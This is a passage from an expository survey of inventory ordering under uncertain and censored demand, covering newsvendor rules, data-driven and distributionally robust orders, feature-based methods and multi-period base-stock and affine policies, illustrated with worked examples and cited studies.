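| 0 | 430 | 320 |
| 1 | 330 | 180 |
| 2 | 260 | 110 |
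| 5 | 170 | 100 |

If the shop had seen all 50 demands in full, the best possible guarantee would be about 96. With the new rule, five full records and 45 censored ones therefore give almost as good a guarantee as 50 full ones. The rule picks one of the recorded sales figures, or one end of the range, at random, with probabilities that a linear programme calculates from the pattern of stockouts. Without any full records, the rule's guarantee is 320, the same as the hedging formula gives for a stock of 160 that always sells out, so no rule could do better.

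Ordering 200 instead of 160 leaves at most 40 extra units, which cost 400. Five such orders cost at most 2,000 extra and lower the Kaplan–Meier guarantee by 260 per period, so in worst-case terms the savings cover the extra cost within eight periods.

In every case Kumar and Mouchtaki examined, the Kaplan–Meier guarantee stopped improving after a few tens of censored records. Having 95 records at a stock of 140 and 5 at 200 gave about the same guarantee as having all 100 at 180. For a seller who treats sales as demand, extra censored records can do harm because they outweigh the few full ones. Kumar and Mouchtaki also found that a rule by Fan, Chen and Zhou, which needs only sales and stock levels, performed almost exactly as well as Kaplan–Meier, which also needs a record of whether any sale was lost.

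### When stock levels follow a forecast

All of this assumes that past stock levels were unrelated to demand. In practice, a manager who expects a busy day stocks more, so the days with enough stock to record all of demand are not typical. Chen, Jin and Qin (2026) study records of this kind in *The Data Debt of Stockouts*. They assume that, at each demand level, the odds that demand stops there rather than going higher differ by a factor of at most Γ between days with hidden demand and days with recorded demand. If Γ is 1, the two groups are alike and the method gives the Kaplan–Meier estimate.

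Their opening example is an item for which demand is zero or one. Recorded demand is zero in 20% of periods and one in another 20%, and the seller had no stock in the other 60%. With Γ = 11, out-of-stock periods with no demand could make up 5% to 55% of all periods, so the overall chance of no demand is between 25% and 75%. Placing an order costs 0.30, a leftover costs 0.20 and a missed sale costs 0.80. The seller should order if the chance of no demand is 25% but not if it is 75%, and the wrong choice costs an extra 0.25 on average. Chen and colleagues call this smallest achievable worst-case regret the data debt. Unlike in the earlier cases, the seller has seen every possible level of demand but cannot tell how common each one is.

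Leftover stock can create a debt where single periods have none. Suppose a unit costs 0.70, a missed sale costs 1, and in each of two periods the chance of a customer is somewhere between 0.35 and 0.65. In a single period the seller should never order, whatever the chance is. But a unit bought at the start and kept can serve a customer in either period, and the chance that at least one comes lies between 0.58 and 0.88. Buying might therefore be right or wrong:

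- Never ordering has a regret of up to 0.1775.
- Buying one unit at the start has a regret of up to 0.1225, which is the data debt.

Choosing at random, with a 59% chance of buying, lowers the worst-case average regret to 0.072 but does not remove it.

A longer record brings the seller closer to the debt but cannot reduce it. The number of records needed to get within a given distance of the debt grows in proportion to Γ. In one simulation, increasing the records from 250 to 1,000 improved the guarantee on worst-case regret from 0.217 to 0.150 but left the true worst-case regret of the chosen orders at 0.077. The seller also has to choose Γ. If the value is too low, the estimated set of distributions can miss the true one, and more records can make this more likely. When the true value was 3 and the researchers assumed 1.5, the set contained the true distribution 98.5% of the time with 100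 records, but only 25% of the time with 1,000. To measure Γ, Chen and colleagues suggest an audit in which the seller notes the stock it intended to hold and then, in randomly chosen periods, makes sure that it sees all of demand.

### Ordering more in order to learn

A seller who is still placing orders can uncover hidden demand by ordering more today, though the extra stock may go to waste. Studies since the 1980s that start with a prior belief about demand have found that the best order is somewhat larger than the one that looks best for the current period alone. The methods below need no prior. They are judged by cumulative regret over T periods, assuming that each period's leftovers perish.

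*A Nonparametric Asymptotic Analysis of Inventory Planning with Censored Demand* (Huh and Rusmevichientong, 2009) gives a rule for adjusting the order after each period. After a stockout, one more unit would have saved c_u, so the order rises by c_u times a step size. After leftovers, one unit fewer would have saved c_o, so the order falls by c_o times the step size. If the step size is 0.1, the shop adds 4 units after a stockout and removes 1 after leftovers. The rises and falls cancel out when the shop runs out one period in five, as the critical-ratio rule requires. The steps shrink over time so that the order can settle.

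The method only needs to know whether the stock ran out, so it works just as well when demand is censored. Its cumulative regret over T periods grows like √T, or like log T if demand has a density that stays above some positive level. When demand comes in whole units, a shop that sells its last unit cannot tell whether anyone else wanted one, so the √T rate requires a record of whether the shop lost a sale.

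For demand in whole units, Besbes and Muharremoglu (2013), in *On Implications of Demand Censoring in the Newsvendor Problem*, use a policy in which the seller orders what looks best on the evidence so far, except in exploration periods, when it orders more to see demand that the usual stock would hide. After k explorations, the chance that the seller still prefers the wrong order shrinks exponentially in k. Over T periods, exploring costs an amount proportional to k, and continuing with a wrong order costs an amount proportional to T, so the expected total is smallest when k grows like log T. Cumulative regret then grows like log T as well.

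They also proved how fast regret must grow in each setting:

| Demand | Record | Best order clearly better than the alternatives | Cost may be nearly flat around the best order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | All demand | log T | √T |
| Continuous | Sales only | log T | √T |
| Whole units | All demand | Constant | √T |
| Whole units | Sales only | log T | √T |

Censoring changes how fast regret grows only when demand comes in whole units and one order quantity is clearly best. In that case, a seller with full demand records eventually stops making mistakes, so its regret stays constant, but a seller who sees only sales has to keep exploring. Besbes and Muharremoglu show that a partial record of lost sales is enough to keep regret constant.

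*Adaptive Data-Driven Inventory Control with Censored Demand Based on Kaplan-Meier Estimator* (Huh, Levi and colleagues, 2011) offers a third approach for steady demand. The seller updates the Kaplan–Meier estimate of the demand distribution as sales come in and uses it to set each order. When demand comes in whole units, the order quantities converge to the best quantity, but the analysis gives no rate of convergence.

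### Demand that follows no distribution

Lugosi, Markakis and Neu (2017), in *On the Hardness of Inventory Management with Censored Demand Data*, drop the assumption that demand comes from a fixed distribution. An adversary may choose any sequence of demands in advance, and the seller competes with the best fixed order in hindsight. Their method rests on another way of writing the cost:

cost(q, D) = c_u·D + c_o·q − (c_u + c_o)·min(q, D)

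The first term is the same for every order, so the shop can compare two orders using only the sales each would have made. From its sales at one stock level, it can work out what any smaller stock would have sold. If it orders 120 and sells out, it knows that an order of 100 would have cost 800 more, but it can't tell what an order of 140 would have cost.

The seller lists the possible order levels and gives each the same weight. In every period it then takes these steps:

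1. Pick a level at random, with probability almost proportional to its weight. Every level keeps a tiny minimum probability.
2. After the sales, estimate the cost of every level up to the one picked, leaving out the term c_u·D and adding a constant that keeps the estimates positive.
3. Divide each estimate by the probability of having ordered at least that much. This makes up for the periods in which a smaller order gave no information about the level.
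4. Shrink each weight exponentially in its estimated cost.

The expected cumulative regret grows at most like √(T·log T), and no method can do better than √T. The number of order levels matters only through its logarithm. The random choice already varies the stock enough that the minimum probability in step 1 can be very small, so the seller almost never orders a level purely to learn. Lugosi and colleagues conclude that deliberate exploration and censoring both have little effect on regret. Their conclusion holds at the scale of √T, which is too coarse to show the difference between constant and log T regret that Besbes and Muharremoglu found for steady demand.

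The guarantee is also very loose for a small seller. If the shop chooses among 21 stock levels from 0 to 200, the bound is about 9,800 per period over 1,000 periods, although no single period can cost more than 8,000.

In their simulations, over 100,000 periods of steady demand, the randomised rule had about ten times the regret of Besbes and Muharremoglu's. In a second experiment, they lowered demand sharply for 30,000 periods and then restored it. Besbes and Muharremoglu's rule kept relying on outdated exploration, and its regret grew in proportion to time. The randomised rule adapted, and its cost was close to that of a version that saw all of demand. A variant adapted faster still by returning a small share of the total weight to every level in each period, so that levels could recover after a bad spell. Huh and Rusmevichientong's simple adjustments beat both randomised rules in both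 experiments. However, without a record of lost sales, these adjustments have no guarantee when demand comes in whole units, and Lugosi and colleagues show that they can then go wrong even if demand never changes.

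## Ordering from forecasts and product features

The rules so far treat every period alike. But most sellers know something about the day they are ordering for, such as the weekday, the price or the weather forecast. They can use these facts, which researchers call features, to forecast demand.

A forecast is usually a single number, and the best order is a different number. Ban and Rudin (2019), in *The Big Data Newsvendor*, describe demand as a weighted sum of features plus a random error. The best order is then

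q = forecast + η-quantile of the forecast error

Suppose the features explain much of the variation in the shop's demand, so that its forecast errors are normal with a standard deviation of 20 instead of 40. The shop should order 130 + 0.842 × 20, or about 147, on a day with a forecast of 130, and about 87 on a day with a forecast of 70. Its expected cost is 280, half what it would be without the forecast. If the shop ordered exactly the forecast, its expected cost would be 399.

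The shop can sort ten past errors and add the eighth smallest to its forecast, without assuming that errors are normally distributed. If errors are larger on some days, such as Saturdays, those days need their own quantile. The errors should also come from days that the shop did not use to fit the forecast. Suppose it fits a regression with 15 coefficients to 50 days, and the part of demand that no forecast could predict has a standard deviation of 20. The errors will have a standard deviation of about 17 on those 50 days and about 24 on new days. A shop that used the first figure would add 14 units when it should add 20.

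### Two routes from features to an order

A seller who follows the formula estimates demand first and chooses the order afterwards. The alternative is to fit the order directly. The seller writes

q = a + b₁·(first feature) + b₂·(second feature) + …

and picks the coefficients that would have given the lowest average cost on past days. This is a linear programme, which statisticians know as quantile regression. Without any features it gives the empirical order, and with only the weekday as a feature it gives each weekday its own empirical order. With many features the coefficients start to fit noise, so Ban and Rudin add a penalty on their size.

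Their other direct method uses weights on past days instead of coefficients. The seller uses a function called a kernel to weight each past day by how similar its features are to today's. The order is the smallest past demand for which the days with demand at or below it have at least a share η of the total weight.

Ban and Rudin argue for the direct route because a demand model is hard to get right with many features, and its errors carry over into the order. When the model is right, however, the direct route may offer little benefit. They cite an example by Liyanage and Shanthikumar in which the seller knows that demand is exponential but not its mean. If the shop has ten records and the true mean is 100, estimating the mean first leads it to order 1.61 times average past demand. The multiple with the lowest expected cost is 1.58, which lowers that cost only from 1,733.7 to 1,733.1.

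Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Decision-making with Side Information*, also cite a proof that, in some problems where cost is proportional to the unknown quantity, methods that estimate first learn faster than methods that choose the decision directly. The proof does not cover the newsvendor, whose cost has a kink where demand equals the order, but it shows that direct methods are not always better.

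### The hospital test

Ban and Rudin tested both approaches on nurse staffing in the emergency room of a large British teaching hospital, using patient counts for every two hours from July 2008 to June 2009. They assumed a demand of one nurse for every five patients. Agency nurses, who cover shortages, cost 2.5 times as much per hour as regular staff. Ban and Rudin trained the methods on 16 weeks of data, tuned them on another eight weeks and tested them on eight more.

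The benchmark was the empirical order for each day of the week, which the paper describes as close to hospital practice. Some methods also used features computed from past demand, such as its average.

| Method | Average cost | Saving against the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical order by weekday | 1.52 | – |
| Scarf's rule | 1.59 | None |
| Regression forecast plus normal error | 1.28 | 16% |
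| Direct linear rule | 1.33 | 13% |
| Direct linear rule with penalty and extra features | 1.17 | 23% |
| Kernel weights and extra features | 1.16 | 24% |
| Regression forecast with extra features | 12.57 | None |

The kernel rule would save the hospital about £46,600 a year and the plain forecast about £31,000. The evidence for using features is clearer than the evidence for the direct route. The 95% confidence intervals are about ±0.10 for the forecast rule and ±0.14 for the kernel rule, so the gap of 0.12 could be due to chance. With the same basic features, the forecast did slightly better than the direct linear rule. The feature-based rules also used the time of day, which the benchmark did not, and this probably explains part of the saving. The strongest evidence for the direct route is in the last row, where adding the extra features made the forecast rule useless but improved the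 kernel rule.

The cost ratio is questionable too. Ban and Rudin set the underage cost at 2.5 and the overage cost at 1, which gives a critical ratio of 0.71. But a hospital that pays 2.5 for an agency nurse saves the 1 it would have paid a regular nurse, so the shortage costs it only 1.5. The ratio should then be 0.6, unless understaffing does other harm.

In later work on emergency staffing, Columbia Business School's *AI Driven Nurse Staffing Can Cut Costs and Maintain Patient Access* reports that staffing based on predicted patient numbers cut costs by more than $160 an hour, or about $1.4 million a year for one department.

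### Few days share the same features

Each extra feature divides the past records into smaller groups. A retailer with 24 departments that also tracks the month and the weekday has 2,016 combinations, so 100 past records cover at most 5% of them. If one feature is a continuous quantity such as temperature, almost every past day is unique. A rule free to choose any order for each combination would then order each past day's exact demand, at zero cost on past data, but would give no order for a new day. In Ban and Rudin's bound for linear demand, halving one error term takes more than a hundred times as many records when there are ten features.

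Two weekdays are enough to illustrate the problem. Suppose the shop has six records for each:

- Tuesdays: 50, 60, 70, 75, 80, 110
- Saturdays: 90, 110, 120, 130, 160, 190

With η = 0.8, the empirical order is the fifth smallest of six observed demands. If the shop splits the record by weekday, it orders 80 on Tuesdays and 160 on Saturdays. If it pools all twelve days, it orders the tenth smallest demand, 130, on both.

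On this record the split orders cost 412.5 a day on average and the pooled order costs 637.5. The comparison is biased towards splitting because the shop chose the orders using the same days. If the two weekdays had the same normal distribution of demand, splitting would roughly double the extra cost (the regret), because regret then shrinks like 1/n. If their demand differs, pooling gives too much stock on Tuesdays and too little on Saturdays, and Ban and Rudin prove that no amount of data corrects this.

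### A robust compromise

In *Optimal Robust Policy for Feature-Based Newsvendor*, Zhang, Yang and Gao (2021) find an order between the two extremes. Their ambiguity set contains every joint distribution of features and demand within a type-1 Wasserstein distance r of the recorded data, so probability can move between feature values as well as between demand levels. They let the order depend on the features in any way.

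When c_u is at least c_o, they prove that the best orders minimise

average cost on the record + r·c_u·max(1, steepest slope)

The slope between two feature values is the difference between their orders divided by the distance between the values. Without features, the slope is zero and the penalty is r·c_u, which doesn't depend on the order, so the radius had no effect on the order in the earlier type-1 case. With features, the penalty discourages large differences between the orders for similar days. If the features can move but the demands stay fixed, the 1 in the formula disappears.

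If the shop uses that simpler version and sets the distance between Tuesday and Saturday at 1, the radius is the largest share of probability that can move from one day to the other.

| Radius | Tuesday order | Saturday order | Average cost on the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (split) | 80 | 160 | 412.5 |
| 5% | 110 | 160 | 437.5 |
| 10% | 110 | 130 | 537.5 |
| 15% or more (pooled) | 130 | 130 | 637.5 |

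The Tuesday order changes first because leftovers are cheap. Raising it from 80 to 110 adds 25 to the average daily cost, while lowering the Saturday order from 160 to 130 adds 100.

The same method gives orders for days with no records. Zhang and colleagues choose the order that minimises the steepest slope between the new feature value and any recorded one. Between two recorded values, this is an average weighted towards the nearer one. At a radius of 5%, the shop would order 135 on Thursday, which is midway between Tuesday and Saturday, and 122.5 on Wednesday, which is closer to Tuesday. For a day very unlike any in the record, the order is close to the midpoint between the lowest and highest recorded orders. A linear programme finds the orders for the recorded values, and a small one finds each new order.

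### Results on retail records

Zhang and colleagues compared their rule with seven others on two years of retail demand, using the department, month and weekday as features. They trained each method on 20, 40 or 100 records and tested it on 3,293 others. They chose the radius by cross-validation. The table shows average costs when a missed sale costs five times as much as an unsold item.

| Past records | Robust rule | Kernel weights | Nearest neighbours | Random forest | Linear rule with penalty |
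|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 24.9 | 26.5 | 28.7 | 27.3 | 30.6 |
| 40 | 23.4 | 26.3 | 27.8 | 29.1 | 27.7 |
| 100 | 20.5 | 25.8 | 22.4 | 28.0 | 23.4 |

The nearest-neighbour rule uses only the most similar past days, and a random forest groups days with many decision trees. The robust rule had the lowest average cost in eight of the nine combinations of costs and record lengths, by 3 to 11%. In the ninth, with 100 records and equal unit costs, nearest neighbours cost about 3% less.

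The test favours a method designed for small samples. The full training set had 9,877 records, but the researchers never used more than 100 at a time. The forests did no better with 100 records than with 20, so they probably learned little from the features with so few records. The demand data come from FoodMart, a sample database distributed with Pentaho's business software, although Zhang and colleagues describe them as real-world data. In their simulations with 5,000 features, the robust rule did best with 10 or 100 records and unequal costs. With 1,000 records and equal costs, the linear and kernel rules clearly beat it.

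### Moving days without looking at demand

At a radius of 10%, the shop's Saturday order falls to 130 because the least favourable distribution turns the busiest Saturdays into Tuesdays, leaving quieter ones. Nothing in the shop's experience suggests that this could happen only to busy Saturdays.

Yang and colleagues, in work since published in *Operations Research*, exclude such cases with a causal transport distance. It works like the Wasserstein distance, except that a day's new features may depend only on its old features, not on its demand. They justify the restriction by the direction of cause, since weather and location affect demand at a vending machine but demand does not affect the weather.

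For the shop, a 10% move now turns one Saturday in five into a Tuesday, regardless of whether that Saturday was busy or quiet. The demand distribution on the remaining Saturdays therefore stays the same, and so does the Saturday order of 160. The Tuesday order rises to 110, as before. Both orders stay at these levels up to a radius of about 21%, whereas the Wasserstein set already pools the two days at 15%.

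In general, a convex programme gives the orders for recorded feature values. Each new value has an interval of equally good orders, and Zhang and colleagues' slope rule always picks one inside it. If every feature value has only one record, the causal and Wasserstein sets give the same orders, because the data contain no information about how demand varies among similar days.

Yang and colleagues' simulations fit this explanation. They used 100 features, 10 to 300 distinct feature values and 1 to 100 records per value. With one record per value, the two rules performed identically. The causal rule's advantage was largest with three or ten records per value and shrank with more. In individual runs, the advantage reached roughly 20% when a missed sale cost five times as much as a leftover, but the rules stayed within about 1% of each other when the two costs were equal.

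*Contextual Distributionally Robust Optimization with Causal and Continuous Structure* (2026) smooths the causal distance so that the worst-case demand is spread over a continuous range instead of a few points. Its examples include the newsvendor with features and a retailer whose products can substitute for each other.

### Guarding a demand estimate

Robust methods can also follow the first route, estimating demand given today's features and then allowing for error in the estimate. *Distributionally Robust Prescriptive Analytics with Wasserstein Distance* (2021) does this by placing a Wasserstein set around a kernel estimate. *Distributionally Robust Newsvendor Under Stochastic Dominance with a Feature-Based Application* (Fu, Li and Zhang, 2024) also starts from a kernel estimate, but introduces a new set, called the JW set, and derives a closed-form order quantity for it.

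Their analysis uses first-order stochastic dominance. One demand distribution dominates another if, at every level, demand is at least as likely to exceed that level. The results also cover the type-∞ Wasserstein set, which shows how dominance helps. That set has a lowest distribution, with every demand reduced by r, and a highest, with every demand raised by r. It contains every distribution that lies between them in the dominance order. For any set of this form, the order with the lowest worst-case cost is

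q = η × (best order for the highest distribution) + (1 − η) × (best order for the lowest)

This is the rule for a known range, with two orders replacing the ends of the range. For the type-∞ set, it gives the same order as before. With a radius of 10, that adds 6 units, so the shop would order 86 on Tuesdays and 166 on Saturdays.

Fu and colleagues describe such an order by its perceived critical ratio, the ratio that would have produced the same order without any allowance for error. If the shop estimates that demand is normal with mean 100 and standard deviation 40, a radius of 10 raises the order from 133.7 to 139.7, as if the ratio were 0.84 instead of 0.8.

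Here both orders rise by the same amount, whereas Zhang and colleagues' rule brings the orders for different days closer together. At a critical ratio below one half, both orders would fall. A larger radius therefore can't correct an estimate of Tuesday's demand that is already too high because it includes too many Saturdays. Fu and colleagues report that their method outperformed other leading methods in simulations and a case study, particularly when demand depended on features and was difficult to estimate.

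An order chosen to protect against the worst case can earn less in more likely cases. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization* (2025) gives an example with a single product and no features, where the empirical order is 116.6 and the robust order is 111.5. The empirical order earns more under most of the normal distributions in the Wasserstein set. The paper proposes minimising the worst-case regret over the set instead.

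## Reordering when stock carries over

So far each order has served a single period, after which leftovers lost their value and unserved customers left. A shop that sells light bulbs or spare parts keeps its leftovers, and some of its customers will wait. If it orders too much this week, it may still be paying to hold the excess a month later. But it sees this week's demand before it places next week's order, so it can adjust.

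Suppose the running shop switches to such a product. Keeping a unit for a week costs 1, and a customer who has to wait costs 4 a week in discounts and lost goodwill. These are the new overage and underage costs, so the critical ratio is still 0.8. The purchase price of 10 no longer affects the best order, because the shop eventually buys one unit for every unit demanded, assuming the supplier takes back any final stock at cost.

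The price matters only if it is about to change. If it will rise by 0.5 next week, buying a unit now saves 0.5, so the overage cost falls to 0.5 and the underage cost rises to 4.5. Xin and Goldberg (2013), in *Time (in)consistency of multistage distributionally robust inventory models with moment constraints*, include price changes and interest in the two unit costs in this way.

### Order-up-to levels

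An order-up-to level, or base-stock level, is the amount of stock a seller wants to have after ordering. If stock is below the level, the seller orders the difference. Otherwise it orders nothing. Units owed to waiting customers count as negative stock. With a level of 130, a shop that has 50 units left orders 80, and one that has sold out and owes customers 20 units orders 150. Once the shop has reached its level, each order equals the previous week's demand.

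If every week is alike, the single-period rules give the right stock level, because this week's order does not restrict later ones. Demand is never negative, so a shop that starts this week with 130 units will have at most 130 left next week and can always order back up to the level it wants.

This changes when the desired level is about to fall. Suppose the shop knows only that demand will be between 40 and 160 this week, and between 0 and 50 next week, when the season ends. The rule for a known range gives levels of 136 and 40. But if the shop stocks 136 and only 40 people come, it is left with 96 units, far more than it wants for the final week. An order of q this week has two bad outcomes:

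- Demand is 40, and the leftovers sit through both weeks, which costs 2 × (q − 40).
- Demand is 160, and the shop pays 4 × (160 − q) now and at worst 40 next week.

These are equal at a level of about 127, where the worst-case total is 173. Stocking 136 could cost 192.

If the seller also pays a fixed charge for each order, it should wait until stock drops below a threshold s and then order up to a higher level S. Arrow, Harris and Marschak introduced this (s, S) policy in 1951, and Scarf proved in 1960 that it is optimal when the demand distribution is known.

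### Many periods with a known mean and standard deviation

Jagannathan extended Scarf's rule to infinitely many periods in *A Minimax Ordering Policy for the Infinite Stage Dynamic Inventory Problem* (1978). Demands in different periods are independent and have a known mean and variance, but the rest of their distribution is unknown and may change from one period to the next. The paper treats the problem as a game against an opponent who picks the least favourable distribution in each period. Ordering up to a fixed level minimises the worst-case discounted cost, and the paper gives a closed-form formula for that level. The same level is optimal over a finite horizon if the seller recovers the purchase price of any stock left at the end.

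Without discounting, the shop's level is Scarf's order of 130, which costs at most 80 a week in the worst case and about 56 a week if demand is normally distributed. With the price rise described above, the critical ratio is 0.9 and the level rises to 153 for the week before the increase. That is slightly too high, because the level returns to 130 the following week and the shop may have too much stock left.

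In such cases, the seller can work backwards from the last period. It finds that period's worst-case cost for every possible starting stock, adds this to the costs of the period before, and repeats until it reaches the present. *Minimax analysis for finite-horizon inventory models* (Gallego, Ryan and Simchi-Levi, 2001) showed that a sequence of linear programmes solves many of these models. Demand takes one of a list of possible values, and the seller may know some of its moments, some of its percentiles, or both. The method therefore works for a seller who knows only that demand averages 100 and exceeds 150 one week in ten.

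Slow deliveries raise the level. If an order takes three weeks to arrive, the stock on hand and on order must cover four weeks of demand. If demand is independent from week to week, the four-week total has a mean of 400 and a standard deviation of 80, so Scarf's formula gives a level of 460. This is a little too cautious, because the sum of four independent, varying demands cannot follow the two-point distribution that is the worst case in the formula. *Dual Sourcing Made Easy* derives a closed-form level that allows for delivery times, and applies it to a firm with two suppliers. On records from a multinational food manufacturer, the method reduced stockouts compared with traditional approaches while keeping costs competitive.

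### A budget for bad weeks

If a shop must fix its next three weekly orders today and knows only that demand will be between 40 and 160 each week, the worst case is demand of 40 in all three weeks or 160 in all three. That is possible but unlikely, and protecting against it is expensive.

Bertsimas and Thiele (2006), in *A Robust Optimization Approach to Inventory Theory*, limit how much can go wrong in total. Each week's demand is a midpoint plus a deviation, and z_i is that deviation as a share of the largest one possible, between −1 and 1. The seller chooses a budget of uncertainty Γ_t for each week t and requires

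|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |z_t| ≤ Γ_t

A budget of 2 after three weeks allows two weeks of extreme demand and one of ordinary demand, or three weeks in which demand is two-thirds of the way to an extreme.

The result is an ordinary planning problem with different demand figures. Let A_t be the largest amount by which total demand up to week t can differ from the sum of its midpoints under the budget. Let Y_t be the stock the shop would have at the end of week t if every demand equalled its midpoint. Actual stock is then between Y_t − A_t and Y_t + A_t, so the worst cost in week t is the larger of

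c_o·(Y_t + A_t) and c_u·(A_t − Y_t)

Now write Y_t = Z_t + k·A_t, with k = (c_u − c_o)/(c_u + c_o). Substituting this turns the two costs into

c_o·Z_t + g·A_t and −c_u·Z_t + g·A_t

where g = 2c_u·c_o/(c_u + c_o). The larger of these is the ordinary cost of holding a stock of Z_t, plus an amount that no order can change. Z_t is the stock the shop would have if total demand were k·A_t above its midpoint. The seller can therefore plan as if demand in week t were known to be

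midpoint + k·(A_t − A_{t−1})

For the shop, k is 0.6 and g is 1.6. The table covers three weeks, and the budget grows by half a week in each week after the first.

| Week | Midpoint | Budget | Largest total deviation (A_t) | Shifted demand, and order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 60 | 136 |
| 2 | 100 | 1.5 | 90 | 118 |
| 3 | 100 | 2 | 120 | 118 |

The worst-case cost is 1.6 × (60 + 90 + 120) = 432. Ordering 100 each week could cost 1,080. Without a budget, the deviations would be 60, 120 and 180, and the shop would order 136 every week, with a worst-case cost of 576.

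A fixed charge per delivery is easy to add, because software that plans orders for known demand also works on the shifted figures. If each delivery cost 150, the shop would order 254 units in week 1 and 118 in week 3, because keeping 118 units for an extra week would cost less than another delivery.

The derivation takes the worst case of each week separately, and a single sequence of demands may not produce them all. Three weeks of high demand, at 160, 130 and 130, produce all the worst cases in the table. But suppose that week 3 is a holiday, with demand of 200 plus or minus 120, and that the budget is 1 throughout. The worst case for week 1 then uses the budget in week 1, while the worst case for week 3 uses it in week 3.

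The shifted demands are then 136, 100 and 236, and the method gives a worst-case cost of 384. However, no single sequence of demands costs more than 324 with these orders. A plan that accounts for whole sequences orders 124 units in week 1 and the same amounts as before in the other weeks. It costs at most 288, which is 11% less than 324. Bienstock and Özbay (2008) developed algorithms that calculate the true worst case over whole sequences for order-up-to levels. These are slower, because finding the worst sequence is hard in general.

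### Closed-form orders

A seller still has to choose the budgets. *Closed-Form Solutions for Robust Inventory Management* (Mamani, Nassiri and Wagner, 2017) instead limits total demand using the means, variances and correlations of demand, which it assumes are known. By the central limit theorem, total demand over many weeks is usually within about two standard deviations of its mean. If demand is independent from week to week, that standard deviation grows only with the square root of the number of weeks.

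If total demand up to week t lies between L_t and H_t, the total ordered by then should be

(c_u·H_t + c_o·L_t)/(c_u + c_o)

This is the rule for a known range, applied to the running total. If weekly demands are independent and the limit is two standard deviations, the shop's total orders after t weeks are 100t + 48√t. The first three orders of a long season are 148, 120 and 115. The safety stock grows more slowly each week because weeks of high and low demand partly cancel out.

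The formula also shows when to stop ordering. Stock left at the end has no value in this model, so a late order is worthwhile only if it prevents enough waiting to cover its cost. A unit that costs 10 and saves at most 4 a week has to arrive at least three weeks before the end, so the shop should place no orders in the last two weeks.

### Rules that respond to demand

The budget and closed-form plans above fix every order in advance, but a shop that can react to demand does much better. With demand between 40 and 160 and no budget, three weekly orders fixed at 136 could cost 576. If the shop instead tops its stock up to 136 each week, the cost is at most 96 a week and 288 in total.

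In larger problems, with many products or warehouses, calculating the best response to every possible history takes too long. Ben-Tal, Goryashko and colleagues (2004) therefore restricted each order to a linear function of past demands:

order in week t = a_t + b_{t,1}·(demand in week 1) + … + b_{t,t−1}·(demand in week t − 1)

The seller chooses the coefficients today, and observed demand then determines later orders. Stock is therefore also a linear function of demand, so the seller can handle the worst case with the same duality that removed the demands from the budget model. Linear rules are older than robust optimisation. *On the Optimality of Affine Decision Rules in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Georghiou, Tsoukalas and Wiesemann, 2026) traces them to a 1958 study of heating-oil production, and notes that researchers in stochastic programming then largely neglected them because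 they are usually not optimal.

Ordering up to 136 every week is a linear rule, since each order equals the previous demand. In the end-of-season example, after stocking 127 and seeing a demand of d, the shop should order up to 40, which means d − 87 units if that is positive and nothing otherwise. This best response bends at d = 87, so it isn't linear, but a linear rule can have the same worst-case total cost of 173. If the shop orders 0.61 × (d − 40), it orders nothing when d is 40 and 73 units when d is 160, which matches the best response in both extreme cases.

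Bertsimas, Iancu and Parrilo (2009), in *Optimality of Affine Policies in Multi-stage Robust Optimization*, proved that a linear rule always achieves the lowest worst-case cost for one product when the seller knows a separate range for each period's demand. It can still order too much in other cases. If demand is 100, the linear rule orders 37 units and raises the stock to 63, although 40 would be better. A seller who cares about average cost, or who uses an ambiguity set instead of a range, would lose money by following the linear rule.

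Georghiou and colleagues therefore looked for problems with two stages of decisions in which linear rules are optimal for every demand, not just the worst. Such rules remain optimal for any ambiguity set, including sets built around past data. Their main condition is that, after the best initial decisions, the same limits determine the later decisions whatever demand turns out to be. The shop's second order fails this condition because the target of 40 determines it at some levels of demand, and the ban on negative orders determines it at others.

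A distribution network satisfies the condition if each location receives each product from only one place. The flow along any link is then the sum of the demands beyond it, which is a linear function of those demands. Requiring a single source raises costs slightly. In 10,000 simulated networks with 15 locations and up to five warehouses, allowing extra links saved at most about 3.5% on average.

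They also consider sellers who prepare several linear rules and pick the best one after seeing demand. Two rules, "order nothing" and "order d − 87", are enough for the end-of-season example. See and Sim (2010) had handled the bend with a linear formula cut off at zero and at the supplier's capacity. Their demand model adds up random factors that become known over time, so it can include trends, seasons and correlation between weeks. They replace each expected shortage and leftover with an upper bound, which gives a problem that standard solvers handle efficiently. Their rule did better than both linear rules and fixed plans.

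There are still few proofs that linear rules are optimal. *Data-Driven Robust Inventory Planning and Advertising under Product Return* (2026) proves that they are optimal for its single-product model, and otherwise uses them as an approximation.

### When the best plan does not stay best

The linear rule for the end of the season is optimal when the shop makes its plan, but the shop will not want to follow it if demand turns out to be 100, a problem called time inconsistency. Here it does little harm, because the shop can switch to ordering up to 40, which is also optimal from the start. With a known mean and standard deviation, there may be no plan that is best both at the start and later.

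Xin and Goldberg give a two-period example. A seller starts with 10 units. First-period demand is 1 or 3 with equal probability. For second-period demand, only the mean of 8 and the standard deviation of 2 are known. Purchases are free, and each unit short or left over costs 2 in the first period and 1 in the second. The seller orders nothing in the first period, pays 16 on average for leftovers, and enters the second period with 9 or 7 units.

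With equal unit costs, Scarf's rule gives a stock level of 8. A seller with 9 units can't do anything about the extra one, but a seller with 7 can buy one more. That lowers the worst-case cost from √5, or about 2.24, to 2, so a seller who recalculates in the second period will buy the unit.

At the start, however, the best plan is not to buy an eighth unit. The worst-case total is 18 if the seller plans to stay at 7, and about 18.06 if it plans to buy up to 8. Second-period demand has the same distribution whatever happens in the first period, and a distribution that is bad for a stock of 7 is less bad for a stock of 9. The possibility of ending up with either stock therefore acts as a hedge, but only until the seller knows that it has 7 units.

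A seller who expects to recalculate should use the backward calculation described above, which lets the least favourable distribution in each period depend on what has already happened. In the example, its worst-case total is 18.12. This method always has an optimal policy with order-up-to levels, whereas Xin and Goldberg show that a seller who commits to a plan at the start may have no optimal policy of this kind.

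They also give conditions that rule out the conflict:

- If the best single-period levels never fall over time and the seller does not start with too much stock, the same order-up-to levels are optimal under both approaches. This covers any seller whose periods are all alike.
- If demand is so variable that Scarf's rule orders nothing in any period, every plan that is optimal at the start remains optimal. For the shop, this means a standard deviation above 200.

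The example falls outside both conditions because the seller starts with 10 units, many more than it needs. The conflict also disappears if the seller knows only ranges, or only ranges and means, meaning that at least one optimal plan stays optimal. In practice, time inconsistency mainly concerns sellers of seasonal or declining products who commit to a plan in advance. The amounts at stake in this example are small.

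### Demand that drifts

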